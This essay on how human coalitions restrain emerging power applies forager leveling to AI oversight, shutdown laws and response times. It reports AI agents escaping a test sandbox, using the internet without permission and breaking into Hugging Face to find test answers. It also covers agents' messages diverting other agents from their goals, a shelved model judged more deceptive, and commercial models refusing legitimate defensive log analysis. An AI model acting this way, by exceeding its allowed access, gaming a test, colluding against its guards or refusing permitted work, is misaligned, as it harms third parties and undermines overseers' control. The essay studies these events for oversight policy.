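It is hard to see how the first rulers could have forced themselves on people who were used to leveling. Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism*, propose that people first followed leaders voluntarily because leaders helped them produce more, for example by organizing the building of an irrigation system. In their model, followers initially leave a leader who takes too much. But the extra food lets the population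 grow until there is little room nearby for groups without leaders, and moving away becomes harder. The leader can then take much more because his followers have nowhere better to go.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the terms change. Suppose a family produces 100 units of food on its own and 150 under a leader, and would lose 10 by leaving him. The family will stay as long as it keeps at least 90, so he can take up to 60. Several generations later, only poor land is free. The family could produce 70 there but would lose 40 by moving. It will now stay even if it keeps only 30, so the leader can take 120. If he does, the family is far worse off than its ancestors were before they had a leader, although he never had to force anyone to join him.

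The Turkana of East Africa fit the idea that being able to leave matters more than being poor. They own herds, a form of stored wealth, but they move with them, and they remain egalitarian and have no central government. Khan describes how they judge and punish men accused of cowardice or desertion in a raid without any official. The community punished at least one man in 67 percent of the raids where someone reported cowardice. A single case can't show why some peoples have rulers and others don't, and the model by Powers and Lehmann shows only that their explanation could work.

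Hierarchy also had advantages, which may be another reason people didn't resist it. Khan argues that courts and other organized punishment let strangers trust one another's promises, so people could cooperate on a larger scale. Someone who objected to a leader would have been objecting to these benefits too.

The balance of power could shift in the same way for people who come to rely on AI. At first, a company can stop using an AI system and go back to its old staff. Ten years later, those staff may have retired without anyone training replacements, and competitors that still use the system may charge half what the company would have to charge without it. The company then can't afford to stop using the system, even if the system has become no more hostile.

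The shift to settled life took many generations, which gave people ample time to resist, but most of them would have seen only a small part of the change and may have thought the earlier changes were normal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people do all of an economy's necessary work today and that their share falls by 3 percent a year, so that it halves in about 23 years. If a general strike harms people as much as losing 10 percent of that share, the loss in any one year is too small to justify a strike. The loss over 23 years would easily justify one, but by then the strikers can stop only half of the economy.

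A coalition in this position has plenty of time to act but no obvious day to start. It may do better to act on set occasions, whether or not anyone has given offense. The !Kung insulted every successful hunter's meat, even if he hadn't boasted. Elections do something similar for governments, and a ministry could decide every few years whether to renew its AI contracts. But it can realistically decline to renew them only while it still has people who can do the work.

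## How long human coalitions take to act

A ministry that reviews its AI contracts every few years can take its time. A coalition facing a fast-growing agent can't, and it may first have to identify which agent is responsible. If it goes through the stages of a response one after another, the time it needs is

*R* = noticing + identifying + agreeing + carrying out

Foragers hardly needed the second stage, because everyone in camp knew who was giving orders. With AI, this stage can take longer than stopping the damage, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

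### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the closed environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission |
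| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they decide not to stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
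| July 19–20 | A further alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it stops the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down all known work with the main model's family, and two members of Congress introduce a bill on shutting down AI systems |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

The agents were trying to score well on the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. They gained access to other people's computers because it was useful for this ordinary goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing suggests that they sought lasting power over anyone, so they were not upstarts.

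The case is better evidence about people than about the agents' ambitions. A real upstart would probably be harder to notice and identify than this case suggests, because it would have more reason to hide and to leave copies on machines that OpenAI didn't control. People might agree to act against it faster, though, since politicians would presumably be more alarmed by an agent that threatened them than by one that cheated on a test.

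### Where the time went

Hugging Face detected the agents quickly, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to an AI system that separates real signs of an attack from everyday noise. The company stopped the agents two days after detecting them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had far more warning, with an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced the activity to the test, but people testing a model's hacking skills expect to see hacking, so the activity had an innocent explanation. The allies in Svolik's model let a dictator's small steps pass for much the same reason.

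Stopping the test would presumably have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed a result. A sanction on an advanced AI is unlikely ever to be much less disruptive than that, but nobody used it. On July 5 the staff did act, but they treated the problem mainly as a hole in their software. They fixed the hole and restarted the tests two days later, and within a day the agents had found another way out.

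Someone at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how important the messages were. In a forager band, gossip would probably have spread such news to everyone within days. A large company has more people watching, but what they see may not reach anyone who can act on it.

Identifying the source of the attack took nine days from the break-in. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whether the agent ran on a commercial model or one that anyone could download. It reported the intrusion to the police as it would any other. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, the companies connected the attack to OpenAI when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Five days passed between Hugging Face's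 public disclosure and OpenAI's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face could remove the intruding agents from its systems without knowing whose they were, but it couldn't shut them down because they were running at OpenAI. Agents there were still gaining access to more internal systems on July 19. Until someone identified the source, the attack could have started again from the same place.

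OpenAI moved fast once it knew. It stopped the tests and began containing the damage on July 20, and by July 23 it had shut down all the work it knew of on that family of research models, but it missed one little-used version until July 29. Finding everything took nine days even though OpenAI controlled the hardware, had every legal right to act and faced no resistance from the model.

Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for most of the facts. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that people could learn from the case.

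### The political response

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the government order them to do so. The draft is dated July 13, which Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out was before either company had told the public anything. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, so Congress only appeared to react within two days.

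The incident gave the sponsors a good argument for a bill they had already written. A warning is more useful if somebody has a workable response ready, and several members of Congress did. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing AI models on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Two other representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, on oversight of the most advanced models, on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. They had published a longer draft seven weeks earlier.

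Then progress slowed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September, senators of both parties expected no action soon. Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

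On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer, civic and AI safety organizations in a letter asking the Senate for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary promises cover only what companies choose to include. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

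The White House obtained promises sooner than Congress could pass a law. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents.

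According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI before it by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three is law, and the Kill Switch Act is not one of them.

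Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures wouldn't start for another 18 months. In the fast case, AI beats top experts at almost everything 14 months after METR's November report, so those measures would come too late even if Congress had passed the act on the day of the report.

### What one government did in an evening

The American government had acted much faster a month before the incident. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. The company explained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government thought someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse.

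Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that officials most likely used an existing law, a 2018 act on exports that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license. The department had often done this for chips bound for China, but never so broadly.

| Action | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables two models | One department, using an existing law | Same day as the order |
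| Hugging Face ends the break-in | One company | 2 days after detection |
| OpenAI shuts down the main model's family | One company | 3 days after finding the link, 9 for the last version |
| Companies sign the White House accord | The White House and several companies | 70 days after OpenAI named its models |
| Minimum standards under the accord | The same | 194 days, if they are on time |
| A law on advanced AI | Both houses of Congress and the president | None after 136 days |

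The later rows are only rough measures. The accord responded to much more than one incident, and officials might have worked faster if they had thought an agent was about to take over. The early rows measure narrow actions, which are quicker than writing rules for an industry. But the gap between the early and later rows is so large that the number of parties who must agree and whether anyone already has the legal power to act probably matter more than how fast people can work. If a coalition has to negotiate its powers after the first warning sign, it may need more than six months.

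### When a developer holds back its own model

A developer can act without waiting for any of these parties. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

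OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the nearest thing AI has to the sanctions that foragers used early. No customer depended on the model yet, so nobody lost a service, and the company could have released it later if the tests had turned out to be wrong. A poor test result was enough for OpenAI to act, so it didn't have to wait for a disaster.

Shelving a release differs from leveling in who does the restraining. When the !Kung mocked a hunter's kill, the mockers were the people who would have suffered from his pride. OpenAI was judging its own product, with a great deal of money at stake, and outsiders couldn't check how close the decision had been. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, and the July incident involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

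Competition makes this kind of restraint expensive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a doubtful model would cost a company $200 million on average in lawsuits and repairs. Waiting two months would cost it $500 million if rivals took its customers, but only $50 million if they waited too. A company that cared only about money would release the model unless its rivals also waited.

Antitrust law complicates the obvious remedy, an agreement among companies to wait together, because it exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers claim the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounts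 to an illegal agreement.

Even if the suit fails, the threat of one gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint pause, which would lengthen the agreeing stage. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A binding government standard would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another.

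### Deciding in advance

People can save the most time by agreeing beforehand on what will make them act. OpenAI now alerts staff when its monitors find signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning or actions. If the staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. Anyone who wanted to continue a test would have to show that nothing was wrong, whereas on June 27 anyone who wanted to stop the test had to show that stopping it was necessary. OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, is that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would be hard to keep if most alerts were false and each one stopped an expensive training run, because staff would be under pressure to find reasons to call the alerts harmless.

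The Kill Switch Act would set triggers for government action. Some require serious harm from unintended behavior, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others apply before any harm occurs, such as when a system interferes with a shutdown order or hides its abilities from a monitor. The earlier triggers are more useful for leveling, because an agent might not do visible damage until it is already hard to stop.

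As written, though, the bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. It excludes events during "structured testing," and HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that it would not cover the Hugging Face attack. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's systems, but OpenAI might disagree, and settling the dispute would take time. The bill also concerns companies that offer their systems to others, so it is unclear how far it would apply to a research model that no customer could use.

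Its reporting deadline is also long. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two days. If OpenAI had started counting at its June 27 alert, its report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

### Practicing the response

A company that has never shut down a model in a hurry can't be sure how long it will take. The June order gave Anthropic unplanned practice at withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. After its own experience, OpenAI is building tools to stop every test of a given type at once. A drill could show whether such tools find all the running copies, including little-used versions like the one OpenAI missed.

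Customers also need to practice for a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would have the government consider requiring companies to move essential work to a backup or an older version of a model. If a hospital has tried this and knows it works, shutting down the newer model becomes less disruptive, so officials need less evidence before they order it. This could save more time than speeding up the order itself, because a coalition may otherwise spend months waiting for stronger evidence.

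Hugging Face wanted AI models to read a record of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruders had done. The first commercial models it tried refused because they couldn't tell a defender studying an attack from somebody planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

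### AI systems that act for the coalition

AI already helps people notice and investigate attacks, and people could also let it respond to them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks proposed an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI agents that would cooperate to restrain others that behave selfishly or dangerously, much as a forager band united against an upstart. He named it after Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a state strong enough to keep the peace.

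Such a group could in principle shorten all four stages. It could watch day and night, compare what its members saw and cut off a suspect agent within seconds. Hugging Face's experience supports part of this, because AI helped the company notice the intrusion and greatly shortened the investigation. People still made the decisions, however, and a Leviathan would save the most time if it were allowed to make them itself.

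Hendrycks himself warned that a Leviathan could become dangerous. It would have to be powerful to restrain powerful agents, and people might lose control of it, just as they might lose control of Vermeer's hunter/killer programs.

In the July incident, OpenAI found that messages from some agents had caused others to depart from their assigned goals, even though nobody had designed the agents to work together. If an upstart could do the same to the agents guarding it, the coalition might lose its defenders without noticing. Guards would be safer if they came from a different developer and had no open channel to the agents they watch, but both precautions would make it harder for them to share information, which is a large part of why they can act quickly.

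A more modest version would let AI systems pause an agent but leave any permanent decision to people. A wrongful pause would last only until somebody reviewed it. The agent might still persuade the reviewers, but it would not be growing while it tried.

### Fast powers in the wrong hands

Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had prevented a real danger, made a mistake or singled out a company it disliked. Just Security notes that some people suspected it had singled out Anthropic, because the Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February.

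The government restored access after 18 days, by which time Anthropic had agreed to work with it on safeguards and future releases. To the American Enterprise Institute, this looked like the Commerce Department strong-arming a company into changing its safety rules. The result may have been good for safety, but an official could use the same method to make a company drop a critic's account or favor a friend's business.

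Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written about Anthropic's Mythos models, warns that overreaction could do much more damage than underreaction. This is plausible for a model that is dangerous mainly because it finds software flaws, which people can repair. It is less convincing for an agent that might become impossible to remove, since the harm from a mistaken shutdown ends when the model comes back. Lawfare makes the more practical criticism that officials surprised by a new model may improvise, jumping from almost no rules to very strict ones, as when a White House adviser suggested testing AI models the way regulators test new drugs.

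Written rules can reduce these risks without giving up much speed. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey an order first and could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The government would have five days to reply, and the company could also go to court. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown could be reversed. The Act's weakness is that officials could refuse a request simply by not replying. An order that expired unless officials publicly justified it would be harder to abuse and just as fast.

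Other countries would have no say in how the United States used such a power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments were growing wary of American control over models they rely on, and that the secretary of state had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch." A government that fears losing access can switch to models whose weights it can download. A mistaken American order could not then cut off its access, but nobody could withdraw those models in a real emergency.
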